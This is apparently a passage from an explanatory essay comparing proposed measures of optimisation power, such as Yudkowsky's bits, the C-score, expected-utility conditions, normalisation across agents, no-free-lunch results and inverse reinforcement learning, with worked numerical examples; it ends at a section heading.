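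With paralysis, we also have to decide whether the body belongs to the agent or to its circumstances. Alex Mennen, another commenter, pointed out that if the options are signals leaving the brain, the score depends on where the injury is. If it is in the spine, no signal can raise the arm, so the person does no worse than someone acting at random. If it is in the part of the brain that sends the signal, random signals would sometimes raise the arm but the person never can. Two people with the same disability could therefore get different scores. Mennen thought this undesirable, but the commenter who had proposed the measure thought it was the point of distinguishing optimisation power from power.

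Altair objected that random output is a strange standard because it can be very destructive. A car whose controls receive random signals jerks around and hits things, so a parked car would score well by comparison. He also doubted that anyone could list the possible outputs of a forest fire or a car factory. The commenter replied that random output from most programs is harmless gibberish, and that it does great damage only through machines like bulldozers, which people have already built to have large effects, but this means that a bulldozer driver is held to a much lower standard than a typist.

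### Does the score depend on what the observer believes?

Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to using probabilities in the measure. As an observer learns more about how an agent works, its results surprise her less, so the agent seems to become less of an optimiser. If she wrote the algorithm and knows what outcome it will reach, it might not count as an optimiser at all.

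One reply was that the observer should work out how surprised she would be by the outcome if there were no optimiser, even when she is sure there is one. Another gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose she thinks the room would have had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't change the score. If she becomes more certain that the room would have stayed messy without the robot, and lowers the chance to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits.

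This answers the claim that knowledge makes the optimisation disappear, but the default is still a belief about something that didn't happen. A further reply was that we could measure the default with a controlled experiment. We mess up the room, put the robot in and record what happens, then mess it up in the same way and record what happens without the robot. Two observers who disagree about the default can settle it this way if they can repeat the set-up, which they can't do for evolution or a national government.

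Another commenter compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. The taco in the desert should score more bits, and it will if the default makes it less likely. But to know how much less likely, we need to know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what we were trying to measure. The observer also has to set aside any knowledge that the agent is competent, because otherwise her expectations would already include its success. She has to do this while keeping everything else she knows about the world, so she needs to know beforehand which part of the world is the agent.

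### The C-score

levin (2018), in *A universal score for optimizers*, wanted to be able to say that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. Like Yudkowsky's score for plans, his C-score uses the agent's own options as the default:

C = −log (number of actions at least as good as the one taken ÷ number of actions available)

He describes this as a contest against a bot that picks actions at random, and he lists five properties:

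- The score doesn't depend on how much computing power the agent used.
- Nobody can calculate it without knowing the agent's utility function.
- Moving from the top 1% of actions to the top 0.1% adds as much as moving from the top 10% to the top 1%.
- Trying out random actions gives a lower bound that is very likely to be correct.
- Acting at random earns the same score in any setting, under some assumptions.

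The lower bound is of little use for chess. In chess, an "action" is a whole policy for playing the game, and good policies are so rare that random sampling will practically never find one. levin suggests sampling mostly from good policies, with the help of a player stronger than the one we are measuring, and then correcting for the bias. This fits his intuition that only someone about as smart as an agent can measure how smart it is.

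Mennen had two objections. One is that the score depends on how we count actions. Suppose an agent faces ten buttons and presses the only one that works, which scores 3.32 bits. If we count pressing any of the nine dead buttons as one action, there are two actions, and the same press scores 1 bit.

Mennen's other objection is that the score ignores how strongly the agent prefers one option to another. Suppose one agent has options worth 0, 0.9 and 1 and takes the 0.9, while another has options worth 0, 0.1 and 1 and takes the 0.1. Both get 0.58 bits. levin thought they were equally good optimisers, since when no chance is involved, any utilities that put the options in the same order represent the same preferences. Mennen answered that an agent that knew exactly what each action would bring would have no reason to miss the best one. If the agents are choosing with incomplete information,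 the sizes of the utilities help explain why they fell short, because the first agent made a small error in estimating what its options were worth and the second made a large one.

levin himself found a problem with repetition. An agent picks a number from 1 to 10, and the number is its utility. It picks 8 every time.

| Rounds | Share of sequences with at least as high a total | Bits |
|---|---|---|
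| 1 | 3 in 10 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 15 in 100 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 84 in 1,000 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 495 in 10,000 | 4.34 |

The score keeps rising even though the agent found its mediocre solution in the first round and has only repeated it since. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggested choosing a random program instead of a random sequence of actions. "Always pick 9" is a short program, so it has a fixed probability however long the game lasts, and it always beats the agent that picks 8. If that program's probability is 1 in 1,024, the agent that picks 8 can never score more than 10 bits.

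### Two ways to put utilities into the bits

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel took up the problem again in 2023 in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. They began with the idea that achieving the second-best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best. They measured each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upward. Their score is minus the logarithm of the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

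Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10. The best outcome accounts for 10/19 of the total value, so achieving it scores 0.93 bits. The best two together account for all of the value, so achieving the second-best scores 0. It would also score 0 if it were worth 1 instead of 9, because the worst outcome never adds to the total, so the formula doesn't distinguish the cases that prompted it.

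MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected it for a different reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome. Suppose we add a fourth outcome that is worth minus a million and cannot happen. The best outcome now scores 1.58 bits and the second-best 0.58, almost exactly what they would get from the ranking alone. Adding such an outcome pushes the score toward Yudkowsky's original one. The two authors claim incorrectly that it can make the score as low as one likes, but they are right that an impossible disaster shouldn't affect the score.

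They also looked at John Wentworth's way of translating utilities into description lengths. We first turn utilities into probabilities by giving each outcome a weight of 2 to the power of its utility and dividing by the sum of the weights. We then design a code that gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions. Maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length.

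For example, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of 1, 2 and 4, and so probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The ideal code lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits, so each step up saves one bit. Doubling the utilities to 0, 2 and 4 leaves the preferences the same, but the code lengths become 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits, and each step saves two bits. The bits saved are just the difference in utility, on whatever scale we chose, so they are not a natural unit of optimisation.

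A commenter suggested that the scale of the utilities might mean something for real systems, which probably don't always choose the best option. Such systems may choose better options more often, and be more careful when more is at stake. The scale would then reflect how large a difference between options has to be before it affects the system's choices. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's work doesn't provide a way to find that scale.

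### The conditions of 2023

In August 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stopped trying out formulas and wrote down what a good one should do. They assume a finite number of outcomes. The score depends on the default distribution, the distribution that results from the agent's action, and the agent's utility function. They wanted it to meet seven conditions:

1. Continuity: small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
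2. Scaling: multiplying all the utilities by a positive number leaves the score the same.
3. Translation: adding a constant to all the utilities leaves the score the same.
4. Zero for no change: an action that leaves expected utility where it was scores 0.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Convex-linearity: if an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score is the average of the scores for the two actions, and likewise for other odds.
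7. The score should be interesting and not weird.

Convex-linearity, the least obvious of these, amounts to giving every outcome its own score and scoring an action by the average over its possible outcomes. The two authors wanted this to match information theory, where each message carries a certain amount of information and the entropy of a source is the average over its messages.

The last condition is informal. A score is weird if it can change because of an impossible outcome, and uninteresting if it gives no information beyond expected utility.

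Not everyone accepted the requirement that the score follow expected utility. Suppose someone who wants money could earn more in a menial job than by successfully robbing a stranger. The requirement gives the job a higher score, though the robbery may be harder to pull off. One defence is that only useful optimisation should get credit. If the robber neither enjoys robbery nor makes much money from it, his skill hasn't done much for his goals.

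### Why the first six leave only expected utility

The authors' Proposition 1 shows that the six formal conditions hold only for scores of this form:

Score = k × (expected utility after the action − expected utility under the default)

Here k is a positive number that sets the unit. It may depend on the default and on the agent's preferences, but not on what the agent does.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which gives each outcome its own score and makes an action's score the average of these. The scaling and translation conditions ensure that the outcome scores depend only on the agent's preferences and not on the numbers we use to represent them. Strict monotonicity ensures that averaging the outcome scores ranks every gamble in the same order as expected utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem implies that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can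 differ only by a positive multiple and a constant, so the outcome scores are the agent's utilities on a different scale. The condition about no change requires the default to score 0, which fixes the constant.

We have to exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. If we multiply an agent's utilities by smaller and smaller numbers, the scaling condition keeps the score the same, but the utilities get closer to being all equal. If they were all equal, every action would score 0, so continuity would force every agent's scores to be 0.

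Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already proposed scores of the permitted kind. One advised giving up on bits and dividing the gain in expected utility either by the standard deviation of utility under the default or by the largest possible gain, which would give a perfect result a score of 1. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think such scores are too close to expected utility to be interesting. They admit that a subtler choice of k might still teach us something, so they consider the proposition fairly strong evidence against meeting all seven conditions, but not proof.

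### Where bits and expected utility disagree

Yudkowsky's bits satisfy convex-linearity and are unaffected by scaling and translation, but they fail the other three formal conditions. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the worst and the best.

| | Expected utility | Expected bits |
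|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Default left alone | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Even chance of worst and best | 2 | 0.79 |

The two columns put the rows in opposite orders. The agent would rather leave the world alone than take the gamble, but the gamble gets the most bits. The default also scores 0.72 when it should score 0. The bits can also jump. If we gradually raise the value of the middle outcome, the best outcome stays at 1.58 bits until the two are tied, when it drops to 0.58.

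Altair thinks this doesn't count against using a ranking to describe optimisation. On his view, optimisation is just a system's state moving up an ordering, as happens in evolution, and only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between gambles. Suppose five states are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One gamble gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles are worth 2.4, but the second is better if E is worth more than 4, and the first is better if A is worth less than 0.

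*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that this seriously limits the usefulness of rankings, since almost every real environment involves chance. It considers taking default probabilities from a reference agent, perhaps one that does nothing, and then scoring each state in bits. But averaging those bits treats them as utilities. If the five states are equally likely by default, the first gamble averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39, so the second scores higher even if the agent would much prefer the first. The post adds that even without chance, states keep changing, so someone has to decide when to measure them, or how to combine the rankings of states at different times, and the ordering doesn't settle that.

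### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. He starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whether or not anyone likes the result. The agent gets credit for the smallest disturbance of the default that would have produced at least as much expected utility as its action did. Any disturbance beyond that counts as wasted.

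MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For each outcome, they divide its default probability by its new probability and take the logarithm. They then average these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's default probability.

Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, and an agent raises the chance of the good one to 0.9. With only two outcomes, the agent's change is the smallest one that does as well. The good outcome contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9), or −0.42, and the bad one contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or 1.16, for a total of about 0.74 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives the good outcome 1 bit and the bad one 0, so the agent's expected score is 0.9 bits.

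If an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative. Its magnitude is the size of the smallest disturbance that would make the agent's result as good as the default.

| Chance of the good outcome | Yudkowsky's expected bits | Garrabrant's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.53 |
| 0.5 (default) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

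Certain success gets an infinite score because it reduces the bad outcome's probability to zero, and the formula divides by that probability. This is awkward for a measure of ability, since an agent that reliably flips a light switch would score infinity. If we swapped the two distributions, averaging with the new probabilities and putting them on top of the fraction, certain success would score 1 bit, as it does for Yudkowsky.

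The case with three outcomes shows how the measure treats unnecessary change. Getting the middle outcome for certain is a drastic change, because it rules out the other two. But the agent could have reached the same expected utility, 3, by lowering the chance of the worst outcome from 1/3 to 1/6 and raising the chance of the best from 1/3 to 1/2. That change is only 0.14 bits, so the certain middle outcome scores 0.14. The gamble between worst and best scores −0.02. The three rows are now in the same order as their expected utilities.

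Without convex-linearity, single outcomes no longer have scores. An agent that tosses a coin between leaving the default alone and raising the chance of success to 0.9 has a 0.7 chance of success overall. It scores 0.13 bits, though the average of the two scores is 0.37. To score such an agent, we need to know the probabilities that its action produced, not just what happened on one occasion.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel left open how to score a series of achievements, which they considered the most interesting direction for further work. Claude Shannon had required that the information in two independent events be the sum of the information in each, and they thought something similar should hold for optimisation. Garrabrant's measure doesn't always have this property. Suppose an agent faces two separate tasks like the one above, cares only about how many succeed, and raises the chance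 of success to 0.9 in both. The tasks score 1.47 bits in total when measured separately, but only about 1.25 when measured together, because a smaller disturbance that made the two successes tend to occur together would have produced the same expected number.

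## When two agents want different things: putting their scores on one scale

Suppose we know what two agents want, and each has raised its own expected utility. We can't compare the two gains directly because the agents' utilities have no shared unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's formula, k times the gain in expected utility, doesn't supply one because k can differ between agents. To compare them, we have to choose k for each agent.

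Optimisation power avoids that choice because it uses only the ranking, but it can mislead in another way. Suppose a world has 1,024 equally likely outcomes. One agent likes 512 of them equally and prefers them to the rest, while another ranks all 1,024 without ties. The first can never score more than 1 bit, however able it is. The second scores 3 bits just for reaching its 128th choice. We could divide each score by the highest score that agent could have got. The first agent would then get 1 for any of its 512 preferred outcomes, and the second would get 0.3 for its 128th choice. But the first agent would get 1 half the time without doing anything.

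### Three agents that get their second choice

Now take a world with four equally likely outcomes and test three agents in it, one at a time. Each gets its second-best outcome.

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Default mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 6.75 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.75 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 |

For each agent, two of the four outcomes are at least as good as the one it got, so all three score 1 bit. But A's outcome was nearly as good as its best possible one, while B would have done better, on average, by doing nothing.

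We can take the utilities into account by dividing each agent's gain over the default mean by some measure of how much is at stake for it. One candidate is the largest gain the agent could have made. A gained 2.25 out of a possible 3.25, so its score is 0.69.

Another candidate is the standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread. A's outcomes lie 3.25, 2.25 and 1.25 above its mean and 6.75 below it. The average of the squares of these distances, the variance, is 15.69. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 3.96, so A's gain is 0.57 standard deviations. A third candidate is the range, the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which is 10 for all three agents.

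| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain ÷ largest possible gain | 0.69 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| Gain ÷ standard deviation | 0.57 | −0.42 | 0.63 |
| Gain ÷ range | 0.23 | −0.18 | 0.28 |

B comes last whichever divisor we use, but A and C change places. A's default was already close to its best outcome, so a gain of 2.25 is most of what it could still gain. But A has one outcome far worse than the rest, which increases its standard deviation and lowers its score when we divide by that. Both calculations are correct, so we need a reason to prefer one.

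### Equal say

Economists face a similar problem when they add up people's preferences, and so do philosophers when they ask how someone should act if they are unsure which moral theory is right. For example, total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. We might put the two theories on one scale by assuming that they assign the same values to worlds with one person. In a world of billions, the differences between options are then far larger under total utilitarianism, so it determines the answer to almost every question about population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we instead assume that they assign the same values to worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines almost every answer.

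In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose that theories should have "equal say", meaning that two theories someone is equally confident in should have the same influence on her decisions. They argue that the best way to achieve this is to rescale every theory's utilities to have the same variance.

They reject equal ranges because of cases like Sophie's. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She is 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. When a murderer comes to the door, she can save her family by lying. With equal ranges, telling the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony on the first, so her 1% confidence in the second theory outweighs saving her family. Equal variances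 reduce this effect because a theory that puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range, so rescaling shrinks its scores more.

One of their two general arguments is geometric. A theory that is indifferent between all options has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent theory. We can apply this to agent A by treating its utilities as the coordinates of a point, (10, 9, 8, 0). The nearest point with four equal coordinates is (6.75, 6.75, 6.75, 6.75). The straight-line distance between them is 7.92, which is twice A's standard deviation. This ratio is the same for any agent with four outcomes, so agents at equal distances have equal standard deviations.

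The same argument gives different results if we measure distance in other ways. If only the largest difference in any coordinate counts, it leads to equal ranges. If we add up the differences in all the coordinates, it leads to equal average distances from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues like the straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they don't think this argument is enough by itself.

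Their other argument comes from voting theory. Suppose someone becomes very slightly more confident in a theory. This changes her choice between two options only if they were almost tied, and the chance that it does is proportional to the gap between their utilities under that theory. When her choice changes, the theory's gain equals that gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. If we count only how often the theory changes the choice, and not how much it gains, we should equalise the average gap instead of the variance.

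Stuart Armstrong, who worked on this with them, was less satisfied. He writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the project failed in a certain sense, because no method was clearly better than the others in every way. To his surprise, the crudest method, equal ranges, had the best formal properties.

### From fair shares to ability

These arguments are about how to divide influence fairly. Someone who measures ability isn't dividing anything between the agents, so it isn't obvious that she should use the same scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to how theories really compare.

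We can learn little about ability from Sophie's case, for example. It shows that a theory can have too much influence on a decision, but nobody makes decisions by adding up the utilities of A, B and C.

The same is true of their objection to dividing by the largest possible gain. They point out that this treats opposite theories unequally. A's largest possible gain is 3.25, while an agent with the reverse preferences would have one of 6.75. On a committee, the two should cancel out, but this method would give A about twice as much influence. They don't have to cancel out when we measure ability. The reversed agent can gain more over the default than A can, because it loves one outcome and cares little for the other three. Armstrong finds this scale the most appealing because he thinks an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also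 interprets the largest possible gain as the amount of utility an agent that didn't know its own utility function would give up to learn it.

Some objections to variance normalisation also don't apply to scoring ability. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation sometimes prescribes a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously. That matters to someone deciding what to do, but a score of ability doesn't prescribe choices.

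Variance still has two advantages over range for measuring ability. Range is sensitive to impossible outcomes. Adding one worth −90 to A would cut A's score on the range scale from 0.23 to 0.02 but leave its standard deviation the same. Variance is also easier to estimate, as a commenter on Armstrong's post noted, because we can use random samples. To find the range or the largest possible gain, we need to know the agent's best outcome, and in a game like chess nobody knows how well a perfect player would do.

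But dividing by the standard deviation has an odd consequence for perfect agents. If A, B and C all got their best outcomes, they would score 0.82, 1.72 and 1.31. None of them could have done better, yet B would score twice as much as A. We might defend this by saying that B had a harder task, because it had only one outcome worth having. The scale does reward hitting small targets, as we can see by considering agents that care only about success or failure and always succeed:

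| Default chance of success | Bits | Gain ÷ largest possible gain | Gain ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 1 | 31.98 |

The scale based on the largest possible gain does not account for the size of the target. The other two scales do, but they also cap the score of any agent that is easy to satisfy.

Armstrong's main worry about variance is that irrelevant information affects it. He applies the methods to whole policies and, when he has no other weighting, treats every policy as equally likely. Suppose C has four actions that lead to its four outcomes. Before acting, it sees whether a distant star looks red or blue. The two colors are equally likely and don't affect anything it wants. It now has 16 policies, because it can choose one action for red and another for blue. The best, worst and average policy values stay the same.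 But many policies now mix good and bad actions, so their values are closer to the average, and the standard deviation falls from 4.38 to 3.10. If C always takes its second-best action, its score rises from 0.63 to 0.89. If A and C both see the star, both scores rise by the same proportion. If only A sees it, A's score rises from 0.57 to 0.80, which is higher than C's 0.63.

We also have to decide which situations to include when rescaling. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues rescale utilities once, across all the situations a person might face. Rescaling within each situation instead can make her choose B over A, C over B, and then A over C. It also treats every situation as equally important, so an agent scored that way would get as much credit for picking the better of two sandwiches as for picking the better of two careers.

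The unit could also be something that both agents value. Tarsney takes a similar approach to moral theories, comparing only those that share strong enough principles. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested making a dollar worth the same on every theory, but admitted that this could give absurd results for theories on which dollars don't matter. Similarly, a machine that only wants to prove theorems might place almost no value on an extra dollar, so measuring its success in dollars would give any proof an enormous score.

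### Keeping the machinery and changing the goal

If we give one copy of a machine an easy goal and another copy a goal whose outcome it can barely affect, their scores will usually differ. To compare the machines themselves, we could give each one the same list of goals, one at a time, and average its scores.

For any single goal on the list, both machines then have the same utility function, so we can see which did better without comparing units. But we need to decide how much each goal counts. Suppose two machines score as follows, in bits:

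| Goal | Machine P | Machine S |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 | 7 |
| Staples | 9 | 6 |
| Theorems | 1 | 9 |
| Average with equal weights | 6.67 | 7.33 |
| Average with paperclips counted double | 7.5 | 7.25 |

S wins if the three goals count equally, and P wins if paperclips count double. Changing the units of a utility function has the same effect as changing a goal's weight, so choosing units amounts to choosing weights.

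In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, Evan Hubinger looks at how much optimisation power varies across goals. He first adapts Yudkowsky's measure to a whole AI model by comparing the model with a *quantiliser*, a system that ranks the available actions by utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The model's score is −log₂ q, where q is the fraction at which the quantiliser does as well as the model. Hubinger describes this as the smallest q at which the quantiliser is at least as good, but it should be the largest, because reducing q never makes a quantiliser worse.

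This version of the score gives the three agents different scores. If we treat their four outcomes as four equally likely actions, a random pick from A's top three is worth 9 on average, which is what A got. So q is 3/4, and A scores 0.42 bits. For C, q is about 0.61, so C scores 0.72 bits. B scores 0, because a random pick from all four actions would have been better for it.

Hubinger wants to test whether a training procedure works equally well for different goals. The "strategy stealing" in his title refers to an assumption in AI safety that people can copy whatever strategy a rival AI would use to gain influence. He worries that they may be able to do this for only some of their values. For example, a chief executive might have an AI that faithfully tries to do whatever he asks, but is much better at making money for the company than at improving the world. He might then give it more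 and more power to make money, at the expense of his other values. To detect this, Hubinger would train a model for each goal in some set, measure each model's optimisation power, and take the standard deviation of the results. A small standard deviation means that the procedure works about equally well for all the goals in the set.

The standard deviation measures how even a procedure's scores are across goals, and we would still need the average to measure ability. A procedure that scores 14, 10 and 6 bits on three goals has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.3. One that scores 10 on all three has the same average and a standard deviation of 0. A useless procedure that scores 0 on all three also has a standard deviation of 0, but its average is 0.

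Hubinger argues that measuring in bits makes hard and easy goals comparable, since the model only has to reach the same top percentage for each. He recognises that this fails when many actions are tied, so he adds the condition that a smaller q must always give a better result. That condition excludes the agent that is content with half of all outcomes, so his method cannot score it.

Vanessa Kosoy pointed out another distortion. Hubinger suggests a default that gives simple policies more weight than complex ones. Suppose two programs use the same 100-bit search method, but one contains a goal that takes 20 bits to describe and the other a goal that takes 500. If any program that does as well must also contain the goal, the two score about 120 and 600 bits, with a standard deviation of 240 bits, even though both use the same search method. Kosoy recommends correcting for the description length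 of the goal. Subtracting it leaves 100 bits for each program and a standard deviation of 0. Hubinger agreed.

Another commenter questioned the correction because a program with one goal written into it doesn't work for other goals, even if someone could easily rewrite it. The answer depends on whether we are scoring the finished program, which serves only one goal, or the procedure that writes goals into programs, which can serve many. A third commenter suggested recording both how large a change it takes to redirect a system and how much the system then achieves.

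The default may also have strange effects. If someone in a very simple universe writes a policy down in a prominent place, a short program can produce the policy by simulating that universe and reading what is written there. The policy then counts as simple even if it fills trillions of pages.

All of this requires that we can replace an agent's goal without changing the rest of the agent. A commenter on *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* gives the example of a machine that maximises paperclips. As a whole, it would never steer toward a world with few paperclips, but if it consists of a "goal module" and everything else, the rest of it could steer toward many different worlds. Some agents are harder to divide this way. We can offer to pay the coin player for winning, but if she cares more about her nephew than the money, she will keep losing. Even when we can replace the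 goal, the average describes the rest of the machine, while the actual machine may only ever pursue paperclips.

### Giving every goal the same weight

Including every possible goal and counting them all equally can make the comparison useless, even though it might seem fairest. Wolpert and Macready (1997) show why in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, where they prove that all algorithms do equally well on average over all problems. For example, even when the aim is to find a high point, an algorithm that climbs hills does no better on average than one that descends them. The result, which Hibbard adapted to intelligence tests, applies to algorithms that search a finite set of points, learn a point's value only by trying it, and are compared after the same number of distinct tries.

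Suppose each of three closed boxes contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and tries to find a 1. One searcher always opens boxes 1 and 2. Another opens box 1, then box 2 if the first contained a 1 and box 3 if it contained a 0. Each finds at least one 1 in six of the eight arrangements. If the boxes stand for outcomes and the numbers for their utilities, each arrangement is a possible goal. The two searchers have the same average score over all goals, and so would any other searcher that opens two different boxes.

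This depends on the searchers not knowing what is in the boxes. If we tell an agent its utility function, and it knows which box is which, it can find a 1 in seven of the eight arrangements by opening a single box. An agent that can't use the information finds one in only four. So the theorem doesn't imply that all agents score equally when we can tell them their goals. But with equal weights, all machines that do the same thing whatever goal we give them get the same average, so a paperclip machine that we can't redirect scores the same as a machine that does nothing.

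Even for agents that can read their goals, weighting all goals equally makes a strange test, because nearly all the weight goes to goals with no discernible pattern and goals like making paperclips hardly count. With 100 outcomes and ten possible utilities for each, there are 10^100 utility functions. Listing one in full takes about 332 bits, and fewer than one in 500 has a description even 10 bits shorter.

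Unequal weights don't automatically help with unknown goals. Wolpert and Macready show that their result still holds if the value of each point is drawn independently from the same distribution, however lopsided. An algorithm does better than others only when its way of searching suits the most heavily weighted problems. They also warn that knowing the problems have some structure doesn't justify choosing a particular algorithm unless we know what the structure is and the algorithm uses it.

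They offer another benchmark that doesn't average over goals. It compares an algorithm with a random search that makes the same number of tries on the same problem. Suppose an agent makes 100 tries and finds one of the best 0.1% of options. Doing this in a single try would be worth about 10 bits, but a random search with 100 tries has a 9.5% chance of doing at least as well, so the agent's result is worth only 3.4 bits. This would let us compare agents that want different things and had different numbers of tries. An agent that is easily satisfied would still have a low maximum score.

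### Letting the agents compete

Putting both agents in the same world and seeing which gets its way doesn't always let us avoid choosing units or weights. If their goals don't conflict, we learn nothing from this. Even if they do, there may be no clear winner. The paperclip machine and the staple machine might divide the available steel equally, and to say which did better, we would need to know how much half the steel is worth to each. An agent whose goal requires steel will also fight harder for it than one that only wants to prove theorems.

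If we hold many contests, we have to decide whether to count wins or add up how much each agent won by. Suppose one algorithm beats another by 9 points on one problem and loses by 1 point on each of nine others. Their averages are equal, but the second wins nine contests out of ten. Wolpert and Macready point out that the no-free-lunch theorems allow this, because equal averages over all problems don't require equal numbers of wins. It can also happen that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, in which case the results don't give a ranking.

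The contest may also be unfair, because one goal may be easier to achieve than the other. Suppose an engineer wants a sandcastle to be standing at sunset and a toddler wants it flat. The tide is coming in, and the toddler can jump on whatever the engineer builds, so a win for the toddler wouldn't show that the toddler is more able. Chess players deal with the advantage of moving first by swapping colours for the next game. The engineer and the toddler would have to swap goals, which may not be possible if the toddler doesn't want a sandcastle.

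## 2000 to 2018: reading goals and competence from the same behaviour

All the scores described so far require somebody to know what the agent wants. If nobody does, inferring the goal from the agent's behaviour is difficult, because any behaviour is perfect for some goal. Suppose the coin player guesses 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1. We can invent a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those ten guesses and 0 to everything else. Her list is then the single best of the 59,049 possible lists, so she gets the full 15.8 bits. A player who made any other ten guesses would also get 15.8 bits under a utility function invented to match them.

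Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this argument in 2018 against the idea that a very capable AI must pursue goals because it will act as if it maximises expected utility. By this argument, a robot that only twitches also maximises expected utility. So we can't tell whether a system has a goal just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

Most of the replies accepted this and tried to narrow down which utility functions should count. Shah himself expected a system to pursue goals if somebody had explicitly programmed a utility function into it, because such a function has to be fairly simple. Another proposal was to check whether "it maximises this utility function" is the simplest explanation of the behaviour. The coin player's invented utility function fails that test because we have to write out all ten guesses to describe it. But simplicity may not be enough, since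 "pick actions that start with the letter A" is very short and Shah doesn't want to count it as a goal. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued that we can apply the idea to the real world only if we restrict preferences to things that people consider relevant, in which case the observer's judgement is part of the measurement.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from an agent's policy and looked for the reward function that the policy maximised. They wanted to teach machines by example and to find out what natural systems are optimising. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives driving as an example. It is hard to specify exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, but a program could estimate this from recordings of people driving.

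Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. Suppose we label the actions so that the agent takes action 1 in every state. Its policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward in each state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action 1 and action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount rate. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent will collect from there if it keeps to its policy. So the condition holds if, from every state, action 1 leads to states at least as valuable on average as those any other action leads to.

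For example, suppose a robot can move between any two of three rooms, or stay where it is, and it always goes to the study. Wherever it is now, it will be in the study next, so the values of any two rooms differ only by their own rewards. The formula then requires only that the study's reward be at least as high as those of the other two rooms.

| Study | Kitchen | Hall | Fits the robot's behaviour? |
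|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | −5 | −1 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, including this one, because all policies then earn the same. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell limited the size of the rewards and looked for those that made the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. They also preferred small rewards, with zero in most states. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty for large rewards is moderate, their method assigns 1 to the study and 0 to the other rooms. That is a sensible guess, but the robot's behaviour doesn't show that it likes the kitchen and the hall equally.

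This method can't measure the robot's competence, because it assumes the robot's policy is optimal. A robot that wanted to reach the kitchen but had confused the doors would look like a robot that wanted to reach the study and did so perfectly. Ng and Russell regarded agents that fall short of their goals as an important problem for later work.

### Making the hypothesis pay for itself

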